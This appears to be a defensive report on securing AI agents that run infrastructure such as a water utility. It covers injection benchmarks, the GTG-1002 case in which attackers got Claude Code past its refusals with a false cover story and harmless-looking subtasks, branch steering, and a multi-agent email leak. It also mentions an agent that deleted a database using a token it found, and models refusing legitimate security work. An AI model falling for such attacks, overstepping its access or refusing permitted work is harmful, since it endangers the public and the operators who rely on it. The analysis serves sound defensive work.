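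The lighter GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so it failed about 14 times as often as Astra. That difference matters to a utility choosing the cheaper model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that percentages from these tests are not the probability of a breach in real use.

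Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests to collect attacks. In one, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, tool use and control of a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack.

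Gray Swan also runs a standard benchmark that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. The July figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The December figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Compromised within 15 attempts | Published |
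|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December 2026 |

Gray Swan has since introduced a second version of the benchmark, so results from the two dates may not be strictly comparable, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for the version change to explain. Nemotron is an open-weight model from Nvidia, and iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. Running a local copy of such a model protects a utility from a provider's outages, but the model may also be easier to hijack.

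The same model can resist attacks well in one test and poorly in another. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. When Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent, with extended reasoning on and no outside safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time. According to VentureBeat, turning on the safeguards reduced this to 0.5%. In that test, the safeguards therefore stopped nearly all the attacks that got past the model itself.

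Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of successful attacks is below about 2.3% (3 divided by 129). That is reassuring for online shopping, but someone running a chemical plant would want a much lower bound, and tests set in a plant instead of a browser.

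### Many attempts at a small chance

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a success rate of 1% as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. The reason is that an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 1% chance and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

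| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. In a test with very strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 99% after 100. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

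The formula overestimates the failure rate because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all deployments have a 2% chance of failing per attempt and the other half never fail. The average chance is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts, 87% of the vulnerable half have failed, which is only 43% of all deployments. The lower overall rate doesn't help a utility in the vulnerable half, and a utility can't tell which half it belongs to without testing its own agent.

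Skill also favours the attacker. The November 2026 contest covered by Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* was not limited to prompt injection, and only 1,179 of its 4,508 participants ever broke a model. The overall success rate of 2.8% per attempt averages over all contestants, so it understates the risk from a determined expert.

Attackers can also rehearse out of the operator's sight. An attacker can often rent or download the same model, build an imitation of the utility's agent, and make the first thousand attempts there. Blocking anyone who sends several suspicious tickets doesn't limit these attempts, because the utility sees only the ticket that worked on the imitation. How well the attack carries over depends on how closely the imitation matches the real agent, which has its own instructions and safeguards. In Gray Swan's first contest, some attack strategies worked across 21 of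 the 41 scenarios and on several model families, but 95 attacks that succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen failed on every closed model.

### GTG-1002: lying about the purpose

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions.

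Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks like these, but the attackers told it they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. They also split the campaign into small technical tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Security testers do scan networks and try passwords, so the requests fitted the stated purpose. Ranking instructions by source didn't help either, because the attackers were Claude's users, with their own accounts.

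Claude's alignment still forced the attackers to invent a cover story and hide the overall plan. Its errors hindered them too, since it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. But monitoring from outside the conversations ended the campaign. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts over about ten days as it identified them. Nearly all the public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had reasons to publicise both the threat and its response.

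OpenAI also treats refusals as only part of its protection, combining them with classifiers and later analysis that looks for misuse. A utility that runs its own model would have to do this monitoring itself.

### How much alignment helps on each route

The attackers in GTG-1002 used an agent against other people's networks. Someone who wants to misuse a utility's own agent has more ways to do it.

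| Route | What an aligned agent could notice | How much its alignment helps |
|---|---|---|
| A plainly harmful instruction | The harm, and perhaps a sender without authority | A lot |
| A harmful plan in routine steps | The pattern, if it sees enough of the steps | Less |
| False measurements | A mismatch, if it has other data | Hardly at all |
| Poisoned or replaced weights | Unclear, since the attacker has changed the model | Not dependable |
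| A compromised program between the agent and the PLC | That the pump did not respond as ordered | A little, afterwards |
| Stolen credentials used directly | Nothing | Not at all |

As in espionage, an attack on a water plant can be split into steps that each look routine. One ticket lowers the minimum water reserve by a few percent, another schedules a pump for maintenance, and a third silences an alarm that keeps going off. A good engineer might approve any of them. Together they leave the town without a reserve, which an agent could notice only if it remembered the whole week's tickets. Giving the agent a longer memory therefore helps, but an attacker can also plant text in that memory.

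Alignment may have helped the language models in Xia's grid experiments catch false measurements, since a model that wasn't trying to keep the voltage within its limit would have had less reason to check other meters. But their success depended mostly on their competence and on other meters that still gave accurate readings.

Stolen credentials let attackers bypass the model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection wouldn't stop them. Better defences against injection may push more attackers towards credential theft, if stealing a password becomes easier than fooling the agent.

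### Provoking refusals to stop a service

An attacker who wants to cut off the water supply may only need to make the agent stop, rather than get it to obey. A forged warning that somebody has taken over the pump controls could lead a careful agent to suspend its own commands, and an agent that is more cautious about sabotage might do so more readily. The attacker could also fill the tickets with text that triggers the provider's safety classifiers, so that they block the agent's ordinary requests.

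A chatbot that refuses a request usually does no harm beyond annoying someone, but an AI controlling a running process can cause harm by refusing to act. For example, if it refuses to start the pump that refills a tank, the tank keeps draining.

Injection tests can miss this kind of attack. A test that counts only the planted actions an agent carries out gives a perfect score to an agent that abandons its job. The robot in Nagaraja and colleagues' simulated kitchen sometimes ignored the planted text but still failed its chore, and a utility would have to count such a failure as lost service, whatever the cause. OpenAI says that its training against injection also aims to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks, so developers are aware of the trade-off. A test for critical systems would need to report both how many planted actions the agent carries out and how many legitimate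 tasks it completes while under attack.

Having an agent refer suspicious orders to people has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 genuine orders a week and wrongly flags 1% of them. Its staff must deal with ten false alarms a week, or 520 a year. If a real attack comes once a year, they will have learned by then that the flags are almost always wrong. An attacker can make this worse by sending harmless but odd requests until the staff begin to approve everything.

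### When the suspicious order is genuine

When developers make a model refuse more malicious requests, it usually refuses more legitimate ones too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in its coding tests, but also refuses more requests that it should accept. In November 2026, OpenAI tightened the refusals of its two GPT-6.2 models after early tests showed that they resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this limits some legitimate research into vulnerabilities, and that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Such a model might refuse to help a utility's engineer who wants to know whether an attacker could reprogram the pumps.

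Better judgement can make a model less likely both to help with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones. But once a model's judgement is as good as its developer can make it, a stricter setting makes it refuse more legitimate requests.

This is especially difficult in emergencies, when genuine orders look strange. If a chemical spill reaches the reservoir at two in the morning, the manager may order the agent to stop every pump in town immediately and ignore the usual reserve. An attacker might send the same message. The judges who sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic worried that a model would refuse at such a moment.

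The right response depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on how suspicious the order looks. Suppose that stopping the pumps on a false order does one unit of harm, and refusing a genuine order does nine because people drink contaminated water. If the probability of an attack is *q*, the expected harm is *q* from obeying and 9(1 − *q*) from refusing, so obeying is better whenever *q* is below 90%. An agent that weighed these harms would stop the pumps even if it thought the order was probably fake. For the chlorine order, refusing is better, since there is no good reason to add ten times the normal dose.

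An attacker can imitate the emergencies in which the agent has most reason to obey. Phoning the duty manager to check is usually better than obeying or refusing at once, because it takes only a few minutes. This works only if the agent has a phone number that the attacker could not have changed and someone is available to answer.

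## Limiting what a compromised system can do

Even an agent that phones the duty manager about strange orders will sometimes make the wrong decision, and an attacker who has stolen its password doesn't need to fool it. An operator can prepare for both cases by limiting the harm the agent can do, whoever controls it.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The pump agent, for example, has to read tank levels and start and stop certain pumps. Its account should not let it change the chlorine dose, rewrite a PLC's program or delete logs, because its job requires none of these.

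A stricter rule for AI agents is to assume that an attacker already controls the model and ask what they could still do. David C of the NCSC gives similar advice about prompt injection, but the rule also applies to other routes of attack, because what the attacker could do is much the same whether they used a planted ticket, a backdoor or a stolen password.

### Power multiplied by time

The blast radius of a component is the most damage it can do, once compromised, before someone stops it. A rough estimate is

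blast radius = reachable power × time until stopped

If the agent has full control of a pump that moves 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour, and staff take two hours to notice an attack, the attacker can misdirect 2,000 cubic metres, for example by keeping it out of the tank. If a separate controller limits the agent to changes of 10% from the planned flow, the attacker can misdirect only 200 cubic metres in that time. Shortening the detection time reduces the amount in the same proportion.

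| Cubic metres misdirected | Stopped after two hours | Stopped after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the pump | 2,000 | 250 |
| Changes of up to 10% | 200 | 25 |

The 10% limit has to be measured against a plan that the agent cannot edit. If it were measured against the current flow, the agent could cut the flow by 10% repeatedly, and seven cuts would more than halve it.

A hard-wired float switch starts the pump when the water falls to a lower mark and stops it at an upper one, whatever the agent orders. An attacker who turns the pump off can then withhold only the water between the current level and the lower mark, whether the staff notice in two hours or two weeks. The attacker could still keep the tank near the lower mark, so the utility should set that mark above the reserve it needs to fight a fire. The switch also has to act directly on the pump's circuit, because if its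 signal passes through the PLC, someone who rewrites the PLC's program can make the PLC ignore it.

The formula works poorly when a single command does all the damage. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and faster detection won't bring the data back. The formula also covers only one component. If twenty utilities rent the same compromised model, the total damage is twenty times as large as at one utility, even if each has a 10% limit.

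### Limiting access

A short-lived credential expires when the task ends, so a thief who finds it in a file a week later can't use it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a token in an unrelated file, and the token still worked. Expiry protects much less against someone who controls the running agent, because the agent can keep requesting new credentials and each request looks legitimate.

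Permission checks can also go out of date. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. The company using it adds an outside scheduling component and gives the component broad access at start-up. When an attacker later takes over the component, the agent still relies on that earlier permission, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

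Checking every call would prevent the reuse of old permissions. But such a check is usually based on the caller's identity and permissions, and can't be used to determine the purpose of the call. The database agent in OMNI-LEAK, for example, passed its access check while fetching social security numbers for an attacker.

With a one-way link, measurements can leave the plant network but nothing can come back. CISA and its partners recommend this setup, with a staging area that the operator can audit. An AI model on the business network then can't reach the pumps through that link, even if an attacker takes it over. It can only give advice, but a harmful command still gets through if staff type in its plan without reading it. The exported data also needs protection, since the agencies warn that a central store of plant data could help an attacker plan a more precise attack.

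### Limiting actions

A rate limit caps how many commands an agent can send, or how quickly it can change a setting. This gives people time to notice an attack, but a patient attacker can stay below the cap.

A separate controller can enforce fixed safe ranges by rejecting any value outside them. The ranges can be too wide, as in the simulated heater where emergency cooling started only after the harmful state had begun. Settings that are each allowed can also be dangerous together, for example if an attacker lowers every tank in town to its permitted minimum on the same night. CISA and its partners suggest that operators can move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as their processes mature. That could catch subtler faults, but an attacker may be able to make false data look normal to a detector, so the fixed limits are worth keeping as well.

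If these limits fail, an independent safety system can still shut down the process, but the TRITON attack showed that attackers can reach such a system if a network path leads to it.

If the AI fails, the plant can return to older automation or manual control. CISA and its partners want operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be to trigger this switch. They also recommend training staff to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and their own senses. An attacker may trigger the fallback, and staff who have rarely run the plant by hand may then make mistakes.

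Finally, an operator can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. Otherwise a compromised agent could classify its own harmful command as routine. The list is hard to draw up because the same action can be harmless or cause irreversible damage depending on when it happens. Staff can easily restart a stopped pump, but they can't undo the damage if it was off during a fire.

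### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Besides limiting what an agent can do after an attacker has gained control, an operator can design the agent so that text from outsiders never determines its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

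| Pattern | How it works | What a planted instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one item from a fixed menu and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
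| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside data; another reads it but has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | Influence the earlier steps |

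The utility could use the third pattern for its maintenance tickets. A separate model would read each ticket and return only a pump number and a date, and ordinary software would reject anything else. This would block an instruction to keep all pumps off, but a false date could still get through, so the utility would also need a safe range for how long any pump may stay off.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines the dual-model pattern with code. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to schedule the pump inspections requested in this week's tickets.

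1. A privileged model sees the engineer's request and a description of the tools, but no tickets. It writes a program that fetches the tickets, extracts a pump number and date from each, checks the tank level and books the inspection.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program has to make sense of a ticket, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools.
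3. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against rules that the operator has written. One rule might say that a pump number taken from a ticket can never be used to stop a pump without approval.

A planted instruction cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes it never reads the tickets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, calls this a deterministic guarantee, in contrast to the probabilistic protection of a trained filter. But CaMeL assumes that the privileged model is sound. A model with a backdoor could write a harmful program by itself, and then only the rules on tool calls would protect the utility. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that such rules can block some unsafe actions even when the model's plan is corrupt.

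### What the separation costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness qualitatively. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), testing five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. A coordinating agent divided the work among four specialised agents. Every model completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, and the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code for data it has not seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns.

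In a second test, which used planted instructions, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5 in 949 attempts. By these figures, CaMeL would have made GPT-5.5 somewhat less useful with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks in the test did not adapt to the model, and that large-scale testing with adaptive attacks has broken every frontier model tried. The reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is therefore its guarantee against attacks that nobody has tested yet.

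That guarantee did not extend to groups of agents, even when each agent ran CaMeL. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent handled the database text as untrusted data, but pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

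Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. After that change, no attack succeeded, but the share of professional tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote the whole plan without seeing the screen, so the plan had to cover every situation the agent might meet. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, and about half of the steps never ran. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded, but the figure was 28% with one attempt. An operator can't rely on the best of five attempts, because a failed attempt on live equipment has real effects.

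The design also left a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker falsifies what the agent sees so that it follows a harmful branch already in the plan. In their example, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it. A pump agent's plan would probably include the line "if the tank is full, stop the pump", and a falsified gauge reading would be enough to trigger it. CaMeL's rules on data can help if someone writes them well. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that strict rules stopped every false-data attack tested, while CaMeL without rules stopped only about half. It also reports that complete rules are hard to write for real systems.

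Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-authored both of the studies that measured its drawbacks. *INFUSE* (2026), which reports less favourable results, tested Progent, another system for restricting an agent's privileges, and a simplified control based on CaMeL's main idea. Neither measurably improved security, and Progent reduced the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, so they are weak evidence about the full CaMeL system, but they suggest that a company that copies the idea without the full interpreter may get little protection.

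### Advice that nobody has to follow

Two sets of government guidance cover most of these measures, one from December 2025 on AI in industrial plants and one from May 2026 on AI agents in general.

| | December 2025, CISA and partners | May 2026, ASD's ACSC and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | Consider whether established technology would do | Low-risk tasks only, with access widened in stages |
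| Access | No standing access into the plant network | Minimum privileges, a separate identity for each agent, credentials that expire |
| Approval | People take part in critical decisions | A person approves high-impact actions |
| Limits | Safe operating bounds | Rate limits, isolation, rules the agent cannot override |
| Failure | Return to older automation or manual control | Stop and ask a person when uncertain; be able to undo changes |
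| Records | Log the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity | Log all activity, and give agents no write access to logs |

The last item would have protected the firewall logs in the agencies' example of the patching agent. The two documents differ on what should happen when something goes wrong. Stopping to ask a person is sensible for an agent that approves purchases, but a tank can run dry if a pump stays off while the agent waits for an answer. The plant guidance suits the utility better because older automation keeps the water flowing in the meantime.

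The December document states that any action taken under it is voluntary, and the May document contains only recommendations. A utility can therefore give an agent full control of its pumps without violating either.

In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, calls on the US Department of Homeland Security and CISA to replace voluntary guidance with mandatory minimum standards for AI agents in critical infrastructure. She lists four: protection against prompt injection, a documented way for people to override consequential decisions, logs of all autonomous actions, and isolation that limits how far damage can spread. She also wants operators in the most dangerous sectors to assess how likely a compromise is and how much harm it would do. Ewbank argues that companies are adopting agents faster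 than governments are writing rules, and that an attacker may demonstrate the danger before those rules are in place.

The Frontier Model Forum takes a different approach in its brief, though it does not respond to her proposal. It treats security as a responsibility shared among developers, the companies that deploy agents, toolmakers and users, and says that deployers should weigh tight restrictions against usability. That makes sense for an email assistant, where the user suffers most of the harm from a mistake, but it makes less sense for a water utility, because the people who would go without water have no say in the trade-off.

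How well a mandate would work depends on what it requires. An inspector can test whether a float switch starts a pump, but "protection against prompt injection" is much harder to inspect because no current model resists every attack. A company could also satisfy a rule about human override by installing a button that operators would not have time to use. Ewbank herself thinks that general principles will not be enough for 16 infrastructure sectors, and wants the agency responsible for each sector to set its own standards.

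### Creeping permissions and tired approvers

Organisations often give an agent broad permissions at launch, as with the imaginary procurement agent, and may add more later. Each new permission solves an immediate problem, and removing one may break something. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend withdrawing extra rights as soon as a subtask ends, recording who delegated what to whom, and barring agents from changing their own privileges. The Frontier Model Forum considers temporary permissions promising but notes that they suit recurring tasks poorly. The pump agent works every night, so someone would have to renew its permission daily, and the utility would soon be tempted to automate the renewal.

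Approval has a similar problem. If the agent sends 200 commands a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, checking takes 100 minutes a day. Almost all of the commands will be fine, so the person learns to click "yes" without checking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can disguise a harmful command as a harmless one. The Frontier Model Forum says that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Neither group measured how quickly attention fades, so it is unclear how many approvals a day are too many.

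Asking for approval less often should help. The utility could have one person review the whole pumping plan each evening and approve individual commands only when they depart from it. Foerster and colleagues mention that people can inspect the plan before anything happens if an agent writes it in advance, which they consider an advantage of such agents. But a reviewer who sees the same false tank level as the agent will probably approve the same bad plan.

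### Limits that leave the agent useful

The most serious objection to tight limits is that they remove the reason for using AI. With full control, the pump agent can move 1,000 cubic metres of pumping out of each hour when power is expensive, but only 100 under the 10% limit. The limit cuts the damage a compromised agent could do by nine tenths, but it also cuts the electricity savings by about as much.

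Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend agents that each do one well-defined job, and accept that such agents can do less. A company that bought an agent to handle whatever came up would lose much of what it paid for.

The float switch costs the utility far less. The agent can run the pump at any time as long as the water stays between the two marks, so the utility keeps nearly all of the savings. The switch limits the tank's water level, which is what the utility wants to protect, rather than individual commands, and a simple device can measure that level without relying on the agent. The procurement agent is harder to limit in this way because no simple device can tell a fraudulent payment from a genuine one. Its operator has to rely on spending caps and approvals, which also slow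 down genuine purchases.

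## AI-run infrastructure as a target between states

A government that breaks into a rival's infrastructure may wait years before acting. Getting in takes time, and the government wants the access ready in case of war. The intruders who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had been in the networks for at least six months, so a government that starts breaking in only when fighting begins may get in too late. Meanwhile, a rival that suspects the access exists may hesitate more in a crisis.

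### Volt Typhoon

The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft named in 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies reported that the group worked for the Chinese state and had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

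The US agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to move from office IT to OT, so that it could disrupt services in a major crisis or conflict. They based this on the group's choice of targets and its behaviour, which did not fit ordinary espionage. The hackers used little malware and relied on stolen accounts and tools already on the machines, so their activity looked like an administrator's. At one victim they obtained saved connection details for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Dragos later described the group's intrusion of more than 300 days at a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

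China denies involvement. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports arguing that the hackers were a ransomware gang and that US intelligence agencies had invented the link to China to get money from Congress. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had connected the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as an admission.

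The United States may do the same to its rivals. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed code in Russia's power grid, though President Trump called the report untrue. Outsiders can usually tell that a government has gained access more easily than they can tell what it plans to do with it. A government may also want the option of an attack without having decided to carry one out, and nobody has publicly reported that Volt Typhoon disrupted a physical process.

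### Punishment and denial

A government can try to deter such an attack by punishment, threatening to make the attacker pay for it, or by denial, making the attack unlikely to achieve anything. As a rough model, the attacker holds back if

*s* × *g* < *r* × *c*

where *s* is the chance that the attack works, *g* is what the attacker would gain, *r* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and *c* is what retaliation would cost the attacker. Suppose *s* is 50%, *g* is 10, *r* is 20% and *c* is 20. The attacker expects to gain 5 and lose 4, so it attacks. If manual operation cuts the chance of success to 30%, the expected gain drops to 3 and the attack no longer pays. Better detective work that raises *r* to 30% would also deter it, because the expected loss would then be 6.

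In cyberspace, *r* is uncertain because attackers can disguise themselves. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code meant to make it look North Korean, but the US government later charged Russian officers with the attack. Investigators have become better at seeing through such disguises, but a government that knows who attacked it may still be unable to convince its allies without revealing how it knows.

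If a government shows that it can switch off a rival's substation, the rival finds and closes the intruder's access. Threats to punish a rival by hacking therefore have to stay vague, whereas a government can parade its missiles without making them less useful. A state that has been hacked can retaliate with sanctions or weapons instead, but those may seem out of proportion to an intrusion that has not yet broken anything.

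A government planning to retaliate also can't be sure that its attack will do the amount of damage it intends. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine, while the malware that attacked a Kyiv substation in 2016 failed to disable the protective relays.

Denial avoids most of these problems, since a safeguard such as a float switch works the same way whoever the attacker is. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many with no security staff, and an attacker can choose the weakest. Denial works better when the operators that matter most in a war, such as those supplying ports and military bases, can keep running without their networks.

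### What AI integration changes

Volt Typhoon had to break into its victims one at a time. If many utilities rented an agent from the same provider, as in the earlier example of twenty utilities and one model, a government that compromised the provider could act against all of them at once. However, a large provider may be harder to break into than a single utility.

An attacker may lose access to infrastructure sooner when AI runs it, because a provider replaces its models every few months and a backdoor in one model's weights may disappear when the provider retires that model. Poisoned training data might be used again to train the next model, but the attacker could not count on that. A government that expects to lose its access soon has a reason to use it before then.

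A provider may also serve soldiers and civilians with the same equipment, as the satellite company Viasat did in Ukraine. About an hour before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, an attack on Viasat's network disabled tens of thousands of modems. The network's users included the Ukrainian military, households across Europe and the German company Enercon, which lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept generating automatically. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

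The timing of that attack suggests why a government might fear the first hour of a war. Suppose it believes that losing its AI systems at the start would do it 100 units of harm, while starting the war would do it 40. Then it does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40%. If it can fight and keep its cities supplied without AI, so that a surprise attack would do it only 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to 80%. These numbers are invented, and the comparison holds only if striking first would work, which a cyberattack might not. The economist Thomas Schelling described the general danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Each side may attack solely because it fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

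Being able to run systems such as the water supply manually therefore also helps to keep the peace, because a government that can manage without its AI has less reason to act early. It is unclear how many governments already depend on AI too heavily to manage without it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, said that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But he also said that concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking.

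### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

A government can also cut off a provider by physically attacking its data centres. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain by exploding nearby. AWS confirmed the damage on its status page. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size.

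At first it was unclear whether Iran had meant to hit Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military. AWS declined to comment on the claim. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the military keeps its classified work in facilities inside the United States, but that contractors' data and non-operational data at the struck sites may have been affected.

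Three large banks in the Emirates, two payments firms, the data company Snowflake and the taxi and delivery service Careem reported disruption. AWS tried to restore its storage and database services first because many of its other services depend on them, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. None of the companies named in the reports runs a power grid or a waterworks, and the reports don't mention any AI agent that lost control of equipment.

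AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The Emirates region had three zones, and the drones knocked out two. This setup works well against fires and broken generators, which rarely strike two sites on the same day, but an enemy can choose to attack several sites at once. Fences and guards don't stop drones either. Customers with copies of their data in another part of the world were much better off.

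In September, AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of the zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had permanently lost data. A utility that rented an AI agent hosted there to run its pumps would have needed another way to run them for more than six months, unless its provider could serve it from elsewhere.

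### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects. The usual definition of a military objective comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would give a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard its basic rules on targeting as binding on every country.

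The law of armed conflict has no middle category for objects that serve both soldiers and civilians. A bridge that carries tanks and commuters can be a military objective because of the tanks. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by a group of international lawyers, applies the same reasoning to computer infrastructure. If a data centre runs an army's logistics as well as the AI agent that controls a town's pumps, the army's use can make it a lawful target. If the attacker can disable the military part separately, it should do that instead.

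Even then, the attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers lost data or a bank that can't process payments. The loss of a water supply is easier to count if people fall ill. But an attacker can't weigh this harm properly without knowing which utilities depend on the data centre, and providers rarely publish lists of their customers.

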